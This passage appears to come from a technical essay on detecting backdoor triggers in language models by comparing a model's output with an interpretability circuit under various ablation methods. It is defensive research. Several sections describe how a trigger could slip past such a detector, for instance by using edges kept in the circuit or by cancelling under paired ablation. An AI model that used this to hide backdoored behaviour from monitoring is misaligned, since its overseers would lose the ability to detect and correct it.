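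This benefit depends on the features being informative but incomplete. If a retained node's feature is everything the node receives, no other input matches x on that feature. The scrubbed run then keeps x's own activations at the retained nodes and replaces only the unimportant ones, as a circuit does. It would miss the modified A for the same reason the circuit does.

The cost is that clean inputs no longer cancel either. In the additive example from the previous section, let x_e be the trusted input that replaces x at a retained edge e, and let x′ be the one that replaces it everywhere outside the circuit K. The gap between the model and one scrubbed run is

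Σ_{e in K} (c_e(x) − c_e(x_e)) + Σ_{e not in K} (c_e(x) − c_e(x′))

The first sum is always zero with an ordinary circuit, but with scrubbing it is zero only if the features determine each edge's contribution exactly. If the backdoor edge t is in K, it adds d to the first sum, because t contributes nothing on the trusted input.

Suppose K has ten edges and, among inputs that share the same features, each edge's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. On clean inputs, the first sum then has a standard deviation of 2.24 for one run. Averaging the outputs of 20 runs lowers it to 1.62, but more runs cannot lower it below 1.58 because x itself varies. A trigger with an effect of 4.79, as in the two-class example, would shift the gap by about three standard deviations with 20 runs, ignoring the edges outside K. An ordinary circuit that contains t would give no signal.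 If t were outside K, the ordinary circuit would do better because it avoids the extra noise.

More detailed features would reduce both the variation among inputs that count as equivalent and the number of trusted inputs that match x.

### Loss recovered and Redwood's case studies

How noisy a scrubbed model is on clean inputs depends on how good the hypothesis is. Redwood measured this in its study of parentheses with a percentage called loss recovered:

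loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model and L_scrubbed are the average losses of the original and scrubbed models, and L_random is the original model's average loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs. A scrubbed model scores 100% if its loss equals L_model and 0% if its loss equals L_random. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%.

The model in this study is a small three-layer transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. It is almost never wrong, with an average loss of 0.0003. Redwood's basic claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Redwood then added two claims, one about where the first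 two heads get their information and one about how the third uses each position in the sequence. The basic claim recovered 88% of the loss with the first addition, 84% with the second, and 72% with both. The researchers expected the figure to fall because more specific hypotheses permit more replacements.

Despite the 72% figure, the scrubbed model still had an average loss of 1.22, because the shuffled loss is so high (4.30). About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so always guessing a 26% chance of balance would have given a loss of about 0.57. One of the researchers later acknowledged that the scrubbed model did worse than a constant guess. They argued that the result was still meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and a simple recalibration of its outputs would probably improve its loss a lot.

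A detector's usefulness also depends on which inputs account for the loss. One version of the hypothesis recovered 77%, but its scrubbed model had an average loss of 3.61 on balanced sequences. The third head detects a failure at any position, and each position received its own replacement, so one replacement that looked unbalanced was enough to change the model's answer. Since the original model is nearly certain of the right answer, the KL divergence between the two models would also average about 3.6 nats on these clean inputs, compared with only 1.34 for the triggered input in the two-class example.

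The second study tested hypotheses about induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. After a sequence A B … A, they attend to B and make it more likely as the next token. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend, then copies information, called values, from those positions. The simplest hypothesis about a two-layer model was that the induction heads' queries and values come straight from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer), and that the keys come from a head that attends to the previous token. The claims about queries, keys and values recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

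The researchers then let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information from the current position to pass through the first layer, and added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to repetitions of the current token. These changes raised the figure to 86%. The hypotheses in this study didn't use features. Retained paths kept the original input, so a detector built on them would have the same blind spot as a circuit.

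The percentages from the two studies are not comparable. In the induction study, 100% meant the original model's loss of 0.160, and 0% meant 0.213, the loss when the induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The missing 14% is therefore a difference in loss of about 0.007, while the missing 28% in the parenthesis study is a difference of about 1.2. Neither percentage could serve as a threshold for flagging an input.

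### Cancellation

Loss recovered compares averages, as does the 87% figure for Wang and colleagues' circuit, so it can reach 100% even when the scrubbed model's loss differs from the full model's on every input. For example, if the full model's losses on two inputs are 0 and 2 and the scrubbed model's are 1 and 1, both averages are 1, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss for any L_random other than 1. Averaging the absolute difference on each input gives 1, while the difference between the averages is 0.

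Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false hypothesis, as Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) showed in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* with small artificial models whose workings they knew. One model had to add up a list of numbers in which the last was always 1 or −1. Its answer was always 2 too high, so its average error was 2.0. Under the false hypothesis, the model ignored the last number, so scrubbing replaced that number at random. The error stayed at 2 in half the cases, fell to 0 in a quarter and rose to 4 in the remaining quarter. The average was still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for random labels, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

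A per-input comparison would reveal that the hypothesis is wrong, because the scrubbed output differs from the model's by 2 in half the runs. But the expected gap is 1 for every clean input, so a threshold set on calibration inputs would account for it, and the detector would operate with a higher background level of disagreement.

In another test, the task was to say whether two bits differ. The model always returned the first bit, and the false hypothesis was that it returned the second. The model's average error was 0.50, the same as for random labels, so it did no better than chance. The scrubbed version's average error was 0.51, a difference Scheurer and colleagues attributed to sampling noise. They concluded that cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because the scrubbed model's improvement on some inputs can then offset worse results on others. They recommended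 looking at individual inputs, and reported that researchers at Redwood had started to do so.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that describes the wrong calculation, if that calculation gives the same results as the model's. A third artificial model computed whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, but the hypothesis was that it checked whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two are equivalent for the digits 1 to 9, so the scrubbed loss was 0. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it", because calculations that match on familiar inputs may behave very differently on unfamiliar ones.

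This is less of a problem for a detector than for a researcher who wants to understand the model. On the input (−1, 2), the model answers "yes" because −1 is less than ½. The trusted inputs that agree with the hypothesis's feature all have x₀ no greater than x₁, so every scrubbed run answers "no" and the input stands out. The score can't show whether the difference is malicious, but it reveals the difference on the first input where the two calculations diverge.

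Redwood Research described further ways a false hypothesis can pass. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test cannot show which one a node responds to. If two contributions to the output contain errors that tend to coincide, replacing them independently makes their sum less variable, which can make the scrubbed model look better than it should. In the parenthesis study, replacing parts of one group of activations separately raised the loss recovered from 77% to 84%, an improvement the researchers considered illegitimate.

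### Replies to the pitfalls

In the discussion of the pitfalls post, a commenter asked why one would compare average losses instead of comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's, for example by KL divergence. One reply was that many differences in output are noise. If a model's internal features interfere with one another at random, a hypothesis that ignores the interference will have a high KL divergence, even though it may explain well why the model succeeds on average. The commenter answered that a leftover memorised circuit can look like harmless noise on one distribution and ruin performance on another. A backdoor fits that description, so the commenter's argument is stronger for detection. The objection about noise still applies, because interference would raise the scores of clean inputs.

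Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the work on causal scrubbing, suggested testing a hypothesis with whichever permitted swaps make it look worst. One of the people who wrote the pitfalls post agreed that taking the worst result would avoid the cancellation in the post's examples, but thought it might reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is. When scoring a single input, though, the model's output on a clean input may differ greatly from a few scrubbed runs by chance, whereas a successful trigger should make it differ from all of them. The smallest divergence among the runs could therefore separate the two cases better than the largest, unless the runs are so erratic that one happens to produce the attacker's answer.

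Redwood's researchers became less confident in the method's percentages, and a few months after publication one of them wrote that they did not really know what the numbers meant. They proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as distinguishing between the mechanisms a model uses. Shlegeris later called the team's results for indirect object identification mediocre and said the method was part of why they stopped working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models. Someone replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that performs modular arithmetic.

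Thomas Kwa asked whether this pessimism extended to unlabeled sparse circuits, like those ACDC finds, if the goal was only to perform well on a practical task. The only direct reply was that this would probably depend on the model's architecture and how sparse the circuit must be.

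## How the ablation method changes the score

A circuit's output depends on what the defender puts in place of the parts the circuit leaves out, so the same circuit and input can produce very different divergence scores. The additive example, in which the output is a sum of contributions from the model's edges, shows where some of the differences come from. Let b be the average total contribution of the excluded edges on clean inputs, and let r(x) be the deviation from that average on an input x, so r has mean zero and variance σ² on clean inputs. The trigger adds d through one excluded edge, t. The table gives the gap between the model's output and the circuit's before the defender takes the absolute value.

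| Ablation | What replaces an excluded contribution | Gap on a clean input | Gap on a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | r(x) + b | r(x) + b + d |
| Mean | Its average over trusted inputs | r(x) | r(x) + d |
| Resample | Its value on a random trusted input x′ | r(x) − r(x′) | r(x) − r(x′) + d |
| Paired counterfactual | Its value on π(x), an edited copy of x | r(x) − r(π(x)) | As for a clean input, plus d only if the edit removes the trigger |
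| Optimal | The constant that brings the circuit closest to the model on trusted inputs | r(x), if closeness means squared distance | r(x) + d |

### Zero ablation

Zero ablation replaces an activation with a vector of zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over some reference data and its deviation from that average. It notes that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, since it is not necessarily a neutral state for a component.

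In the additive example, losing the averages shifts every gap by the same amount, b. This offset matters because the score is an absolute value. If b equals −d/2, clean gaps are r − d/2 and triggered gaps are r + d/2. When r is symmetric around zero, their absolute values have the same distribution, so the score cannot separate clean inputs from triggered ones. In the two-class example, where d is −4.79, this happens if the excluded edges normally add about 2.4 to the log-odds of the first class. The circuit is then about 2.4 below the model on clean inputs and 2.4 above it on triggered ones.

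If r follows a normal distribution, the AUROC (the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one) has a simple formula:

AUROC = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p = Φ(d / (σ√2)) and q = Φ((d + 2b) / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a trigger with d = 3σ, the AUROC is 0.967 without an offset and 0.5 with b = −1.5σ. With b = −3σ it falls to 0.03, because clean inputs now score higher than triggered ones. An offset of b = 1.5σ, in the trigger's direction, raises the AUROC slightly to 0.983. The defender doesn't know the trigger's direction, so they can't tell in advance whether zero ablation will improve or worsen detection.

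Subtracting the average clean gap before taking the absolute value would remove the offset, and in the additive example it would turn zero ablation into mean ablation. But KL divergence has no sign, so a defender who uses it can't make this correction afterwards. In a real model, zeros may also change what later components do, by an amount that can vary from input to input. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation in two Llama models. For several languages, the larger model retained the most accuracy with a set of heads that did much less damage when removed than the circuit did.

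### Mean ablation

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the trusted inputs and erases what varies. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders illustrate the effect of this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program so that they know its algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which erases the positions, but can omit it under resample ablation, which preserves them, as mean ablation would.

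Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task a circuit must perform. Under mean ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification only has to choose the right name, while under zero ablation it also has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. The ablation method therefore determines which changes a detector counts as departures from the normal mechanism. If a trigger makes GPT-2 small stop producing names, a circuit tested with mean ablation can still expose the change, provided that the components that produce names are outside the circuit and are set to their usual average values.

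The average may be a value that the model never produces. If a component outputs 1 on half the trusted inputs and −1 on the others, its average is 0, and later components may respond to 0 in ways they never do in normal use. This cannot happen in the additive example. In a real model, it is more likely when the trusted set is broad, because the average is then taken over inputs on which the component does different things.

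### Resample ablation

Resample ablation takes the replacement from another trusted input, so each inserted activation is one the model really produces, but it also carries information about that other input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, in which the model loses information about its input, from spoofing, in which the replacement inserts misleading information. They imagine a classifier with two inputs that relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each class a probability of 50%, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from its original, certain answer. If the component's activation is instead replaced with the one from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong class, and the KL divergence is infinite.

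Miller and colleagues saw the effect of spoofing when they tested a Pythia-2.8B circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about the 33% accuracy expected from guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and the model output that sport.

In the additive example, a single random replacement raises the variance of clean gaps from σ² to 2σ². If the defender averages the outputs of R resampled runs before taking the absolute value, the variance is (1 + 1/R)σ². For a trigger with d = 3σ and normal noise, the AUROC is 0.875 with one resampled run and 0.958 with ten, compared with 0.967 for mean ablation.

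These figures assume new draws for every input. Storing a fixed pool of trusted activations saves computation, but the defender then subtracts the same average of r(x′) from every gap. This keeps the clean variance at σ² and adds an offset with a typical size of σ/√R. Storing only one input is risky because its r(x′) could be d/2. The offset would then be −d/2, and detection would fail as it can with zero ablation.

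The similarity of the inputs also matters. Li and Janson found that resample ablation disturbed GPT-2 small relatively little when it had to complete a span of years, where all sentences share one template. It caused much larger gaps for indirect object identification, where the templates differ and the replacement often comes from an unrelated word at the same position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) similarly reports early results in which it was much harder to make a circuit work when irrelevant nodes could take any value seen in pretraining than under mean ablation.

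### Paired counterfactuals

Researchers often avoid these mismatches by making an edited copy, π(x), of each input x and taking the replacement values from it. For a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the copy has 1701 as the starting year, so nearly any completion is valid. For indirect object identification, the copy has three different names. Almost all the other tokens stay the same, so the excluded components compute mostly the same things in both runs.

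This can make clean scores much less noisy. If r(x) and r(π(x)) each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the clean gap has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). That is lower than with mean ablation when ρ exceeds 0.5, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 0.2σ².

If the edit changes the names but keeps a trigger word elsewhere in the sentence, edge t contributes d in both the original and the copy. The ablation then inserts the trigger's effect into the circuit, so d cancels and the score stays low. Li and Janson call this kind of method partial ablation because the replacement depends on the input it is supposed to erase. Their total ablation requires the replacement to be independent of the input.

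Much of an input can survive ablation with activations from a corrupted input. For a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues used 21-token prompts and corrupted versions that differ only in the last five tokens. Activations in these models depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so activations at the first 16 positions are identical in the two runs. Ablating an edge at those positions changes nothing directly, and a trigger placed there would still be present when the model processes the last five tokens.

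A defender who could always remove the trigger would get both low noise and the full effect of d, but they would have to know what to remove. Constructing pairs is difficult even without a trigger. Li and Janson give the example of testing how a model handles "not". Adding the word moves every later token by one position, so the replacement for each later word comes from its neighbour. Swapping two sentences in a set of directions, or misspelling a word so that it splits into more tokens, causes the same problem. Someone has to devise a suitable edit for each task, while a deployed detector must score whatever input arrives. Replacing all of the input's tokens with trusted text would remove the trigger, but that amounts to resample ablation.

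Replacement values need to come from the trusted set for a related reason. Recent traffic may contain the trigger, even though it is plentiful and resembles the inputs to be scored. If a share q of that traffic is triggered, the average contribution of t over it is qd. Mean ablation with this average turns clean gaps into r − qd and triggered gaps into r + (1 − q)d. At q = 0.5 the offset is again −d/2, and the score is useless if r is symmetric. At q = 0.01 the offset is small, but resample ablation can still occasionally draw a triggered replacement, which cancels d if the input is also triggered and makes a clean input look anomalous.

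### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to remove information while causing as little spoofing as possible. It replaces a component's activation with a constant, a\*, chosen to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the original on average:

a\* = argmin_a E[KL(M(X)‖C_a(X))]

Here C_a(X) is the output when the excluded component always has the value a. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average gap than a\*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average gap is an average of the constants' gaps and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If the defender scores inputs with KL(M‖C), a\* minimises the average divergence score on clean inputs.

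a\* has no general formula, so researchers start with the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps. It minimises the loss on the task's correct answers. Li and Janson's version suits a divergence score better because it keeps the circuit's output close to the full model's, even where the model is wrong.

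In the additive example, optimal ablation does no better than mean ablation. Li and Janson show that the mean is already the best constant when the output is linear in the ablated component and distance is squared. If the defender minimises the average absolute gap instead, the best constant is the median of the excluded contribution. Any advantage must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of a real model. Li and Janson found a large advantage when they ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers one at a time on indirect object identification. The average KL divergence was 0.058 nats with zero ablation, 0.056 with resample ablation, 0.041 with mean ablation, 0.030 with paired counterfactuals and 0.0035 with optimal ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation's gap was 89% of the gap with paired counterfactuals, so a minority of components must account for most of the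 difference in the averages.

They then searched for whole circuits with their own method, uniform gradient sampling, which gives each edge a probability of staying in the circuit. The method occasionally mixes an edge's real value with its ablated value and uses the resulting gradients to adjust that probability. It can train the ablation constants at the same time, which is impractical with ACDC because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. With paired counterfactuals, the new method found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.220, using 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit that came comparably close to the model.

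Among circuits with 1,000 of the graph's 32,491 edges, the best circuit's KL divergence was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under paired counterfactuals, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Li and Janson attribute the higher divergence under the other methods mainly to spoofing. As further evidence, they note that circuits found by hand score nearly as well as optimised ones of the same size under optimal ablation, but far worse under the other methods. This argument assumes that the circuits found by hand contain the right components.

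Lower clean scores would make a given trigger effect easier to detect. But the proof covers only the inputs for which a\* is optimal and doesn't establish how the circuit will respond to a trigger. The constants are also fitted parameters. With one vector for each head and MLP layer, GPT-2 small has about 18,000 of them, which is another reason to set the threshold on inputs not used in the fitting.

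### Nodes and edges

If the defender ablates only nodes, the remaining components can still read everything the others write, even where the circuit has no edge between them. A backdoor can then act through connections outside the circuit, as it can with source-level evaluation.

Suppose an attacker trains one of GPT-2 small's duplicate token heads to recognise a trigger word, and trains a name mover head to read that signal directly and copy the wrong name. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, duplicate token heads influence the name movers through the S-inhibition heads, so the circuit excludes the direct edge between the two. If the defender ablates only the heads outside the circuit, the signal still reaches the name mover, and the circuit gives the same wrong name as the model. In the additive example, this corresponds to leaving t in the circuit, so d cancels. If the defender instead ablates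 every excluded edge, the name mover receives the duplicate token head's average output along the direct edge. The circuit can then give the normal answer, and the score rises.

A backdoor may well reuse components in this way. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in the language model Gemma-3-12B and found that they shared substantially more of their nodes than their edges. If a backdoor's circuit overlaps with the ordinary task's circuit in the same way, edge ablation would cut more of the backdoor's connections than node ablation would. However, that comparison covered only ordinary tasks, and an attacker could train a backdoor to use the circuit's own edges, which neither method would cut.

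Edge ablation usually removes more of the model, so the excluded contributions may vary more on clean inputs. If they vary independently, each additional ablated edge adds the variance of its contribution to σ².

Another variant does the reverse by running the model on a corrupted input and restoring the circuit's activations from the real input. Miller and colleagues warn that this lets information from the real input flow along edges outside the circuit. It would be even worse for a detector, because the restored activations come from the full model and may already contain the trigger's effect.

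### Token positions

Most automatic circuit searches either keep an edge at every token or ablate it at every token. If an edge matters to the ordinary task at only one token, the circuit still keeps it at all the others, including any where a trigger might appear. A position-specific circuit can keep the edge at that one token and ablate it elsewhere.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) also found that ignoring positions distorts the search. An edge with a positive effect at one token and a negative effect at another can appear unimportant when the search adds the two, and small effects at many tokens can outweigh a large effect at one. On indirect object identification, allowing effects to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method used different samples of data. On the year-completion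 task, their position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

To compare sentences of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides each input into labelled spans. For instance, "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject. A language model can create and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on schemas written by people. In a detector, an incoming input may not fit the schema. The spans cover the whole prompt, so an inserted trigger word would have to join one of them, and the circuit would then keep all of that span's edges for the trigger word.

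Position-specific averages have a similar problem. If a trigger adds three tokens near the start of a sentence, every later word receives an average computed for the word three places further on. This may raise the score, but a harmless phrase of the same length would have the same effect. Very long inputs cause another problem because few trusted inputs reach the last positions. Li and Janson note that an average taken from only the longest prompt would reproduce that prompt's activation, so they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For their circuits with optimal ablation, they used one constant per component for all positions except the first, where a fixed padding token makes the activation the same for all inputs. This still gave lower divergence than the position-specific versions of the other methods.

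### What faithfulness experiments measure

The choices that define an ablation method often interact. Miller and colleagues describe a method by six settings: how finely it divides the model, whether it ablates nodes, edges or paths, what values it inserts, at which tokens, in which direction, and whether it acts on the circuit or its complement. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination. They then varied the settings for three published circuits.

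On indirect object identification, the score was the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at specific positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, and with position-specific edges the median was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating without regard to position also lowered the score. Some combinations scored below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

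A second circuit, from a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation when edges were ablated. Its accuracy was low when restricted to the positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that it performs important computation at other positions.

Scores varied widely between inputs even when the ablation method stayed the same. For indirect object identification, recovery for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences had recoveries of tens of thousands of percent. The circuit was also consistently more faithful on sentences that name the recipient second than on those that name the recipient first, so a single threshold could produce more false alarms for one kind of clean sentence.

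These results describe average faithfulness, which is how close the circuit is to the model on clean inputs. They do not measure detection, which requires triggered inputs to score higher than clean ones. Suppose one ablation method gives clean inputs scores between 1.0 and 1.2 nats and triggered inputs scores between 1.3 and 1.5. It separates the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, although the circuit is never close to the model. If another method gives both groups the same scores, averaging 0.01, it looks far more faithful but its AUROC is 0.5. Paired counterfactuals can produce this second result when the edited copy keeps the trigger. Measures such as the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which divides one dataset average by another, cannot distinguish the two cases because they are computed without triggered inputs.

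A score's average can also change without much effect on how it ranks inputs or components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on a different problem, finding the backup heads that take over when the main heads in GPT-2 small are ablated. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave AUCs from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking designed to account for the backup behaviour scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four ablation methods tested. Similar comparisons on backdoored models would be needed to establish how sensitive the divergence score's ranking is to the ablation method.

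Faithfulness experiments show that changing the ablation method after finding a circuit can greatly reduce the circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits with paired corrupted inputs, and in the four larger Pythia models these circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With mean ablation, circuit accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 across the five models, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance in the three largest. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the same problem for documentation-completion circuits found with paired inputs. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B had 0.92.

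A defender could easily search for a circuit with pairs and then score inputs with averages, because pairs are available for templated trusted sentences but not for incoming inputs. The resulting circuit could disagree with the model on almost everything, so the defender should search with the same ablation method that the detector will use.

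## How the size and choice of circuit change the score

A circuit that contains the entire model has nothing to ablate, so its output always matches the model's and the divergence score is zero on every input, with or without a trigger. An empty circuit under mean ablation gives the same output for every input, so the score depends only on the full model's output and can't distinguish two mechanisms that lead to the same answer. For example, if a classifier is equally confident in "airplane" for an image of an airplane and an image with a checkerboard trigger, both inputs get the same score.

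### The additive example at different sizes

The additive example shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose the model has five edges and the defender uses mean ablation. On clean inputs, four edges make independent, normally distributed contributions with standard deviations of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The fifth edge, t, contributes nothing on clean inputs and adds 4 when the trigger is present.

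The variance of the gap between model and circuit on clean inputs is the sum of the variances of the excluded edges. If the circuit keeps the two most variable edges, the gap has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. The trigger shifts the gap by 4, or about 3.6 standard deviations.

| Edges kept | Standard deviation of the clean gap | Trigger's shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | Triggered inputs flagged at a 1% false alarm rate |
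|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.29 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 3 and 2 | 1.12 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 84% |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| All four ordinary edges | 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 100% |
| All five edges | 0 | No shift | 0.50 | 0% |

Detection improves with each ordinary edge the circuit gains, but fails completely once the circuit also includes t, the trigger's edge. The best circuit here is therefore the largest one without t. The defender can't identify it from clean scores alone, because it and the circuit that adds t both score zero on every clean input.

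Which edges a circuit keeps matters more than how many it keeps. A circuit that keeps the three edges with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.5 leaves out the most variable edge, so the trigger shifts its gap by only 1.3 standard deviations. If the circuit keeps only the most variable edge, the shift is 1.7 standard deviations.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the trigger acts only through an edge the ordinary task doesn't use. Suppose the trigger instead adds 3.5 through the edge with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.5 through the edge with a standard deviation of 0.5. The trigger still shifts the gap by 3.6 standard deviations if the circuit keeps the top two edges, but by only 1 if it keeps the top three, because most of the trigger's effect then appears in both outputs and cancels.

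The edges must also vary independently. If two excluded edges always contribute equal and opposite amounts, they cancel and add nothing to the gap on clean inputs. Adding only one of them to the circuit leaves the other uncancelled, which makes the scores on clean inputs noisier.

Finally, ablating one edge must not change what the others contribute, a condition that often fails in a transformer. However, the trigger's signal can be easier to block in a real model, because if it has to pass through several edges in sequence, excluding any one of them can be enough.

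### Which edges a search keeps

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't exclude t on purpose, but ACDC drops t anyway because it has no effect on the fitting inputs. ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the average KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, so a lower τ produces a larger circuit. In the additive example, a low enough τ makes ACDC keep all four ordinary edges and drop t, which is the best outcome in the table.

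ACDC's result can also depend on the order in which it tests edges, and Conmy and colleagues report one case where it did. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because the output now depends on it.

For edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based search, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score of an edge from component u to component v as

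score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(x)

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and ∇_v L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. If u's output is the same on both inputs, the first factor is zero and so is the score. If u's output varies but v responds only to a trigger signal that never appears in the fitting data, the product is still zero, because the variation lies in directions that v ignores.

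Its zero score puts t at the bottom of the ranking, but a circuit can still include it. Researchers often keep a fixed number of edges with the highest absolute scores, and in the additive example a circuit of five edges would include t. A score cut-off above zero would exclude it. In a large model, many ordinary edges also have scores near zero, so a circuit large enough to keep them may also include the trigger's edge.

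EAP's estimates are rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the measured effects of ablating each edge and found that the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27) and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. One cause of error is a gradient near zero at the clean input, which makes an important edge look unimportant. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over usually five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. It still multiplies that average by the difference between z′_u and z_u, so an edge still scores zero when the two are equal.

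Averaging over blends also lets the search use KL divergence. Plain EAP can't use it because it takes the gradient at the clean input, where the unablated model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that searching with KL optimises the same quantity researchers later use to judge the circuit. A detector that scores inputs with KL uses this quantity too.

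EAP can also fail when it averages signed scores. Suppose the loss in the additive example is the negative of the output, and each edge's ablation value is its average over the same clean inputs. The gradient is then constant, and each edge's deviations from its average sum to zero, so EAP gives all five edges an average score of zero. Taking the absolute value of each input's score before averaging restores the right order, with t last.

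Some edges lower the model's performance on the task. A search that keeps the edges with the highest signed scores discards them, so the resulting circuit can outperform the model. *MIB* reports that EAP-IG circuits built this way recovered 3.2 times the model's performance on indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over circuit sizes. A circuit that outperforms the model differs from it in output, just as a weak circuit does, so edges for a detector's circuit should be selected by the size of their effect, regardless of sign.

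A third family of searches learns a mask with one value per edge, which sets how much of the edge's real activation to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applies this to models as large as CodeLlama-13B, although that run needed 32 H100 GPUs. The training objective keeps the circuit's output close to the model's and penalises the number of edges. Ablating edge t on clean inputs doesn't change the output, so only the penalty affects its mask value, pushing t towards exclusion.

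All these searches can drop necessary edges as well as silent ones if they use paired inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a task in which a model must remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair. Patching between the two prompts in a pair therefore misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model can't do the task without it. These omissions may help explain why circuits found with paired inputs can fail under mean ablation.

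The searches can also keep t if some of the fitting inputs contain the trigger. If 1.6% of them do, t's contribution has a standard deviation of 4 × √(0.016 × 0.984), or about 0.5, the same as the weakest ordinary edge's. A search that ranks edges by how much they vary then can't reliably keep that edge and drop t. A circuit with only the top three edges would still exclude t, so a larger circuit needs a fitting set with fewer triggered inputs to exclude it.

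### Measured curves of size and faithfulness

Researchers have measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduce a model, which gives some idea of how fast clean scores might fall as a circuit grows. *MIB* tests each search at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. At each size, it computes

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of these values and the line at 1, so lower is better.

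For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, while both EAP and EAP-IG reach 0.03. Random circuits would score 0.75 if they recovered nothing at any size up to half the edges, so size alone evidently does very little to make a circuit resemble the model.

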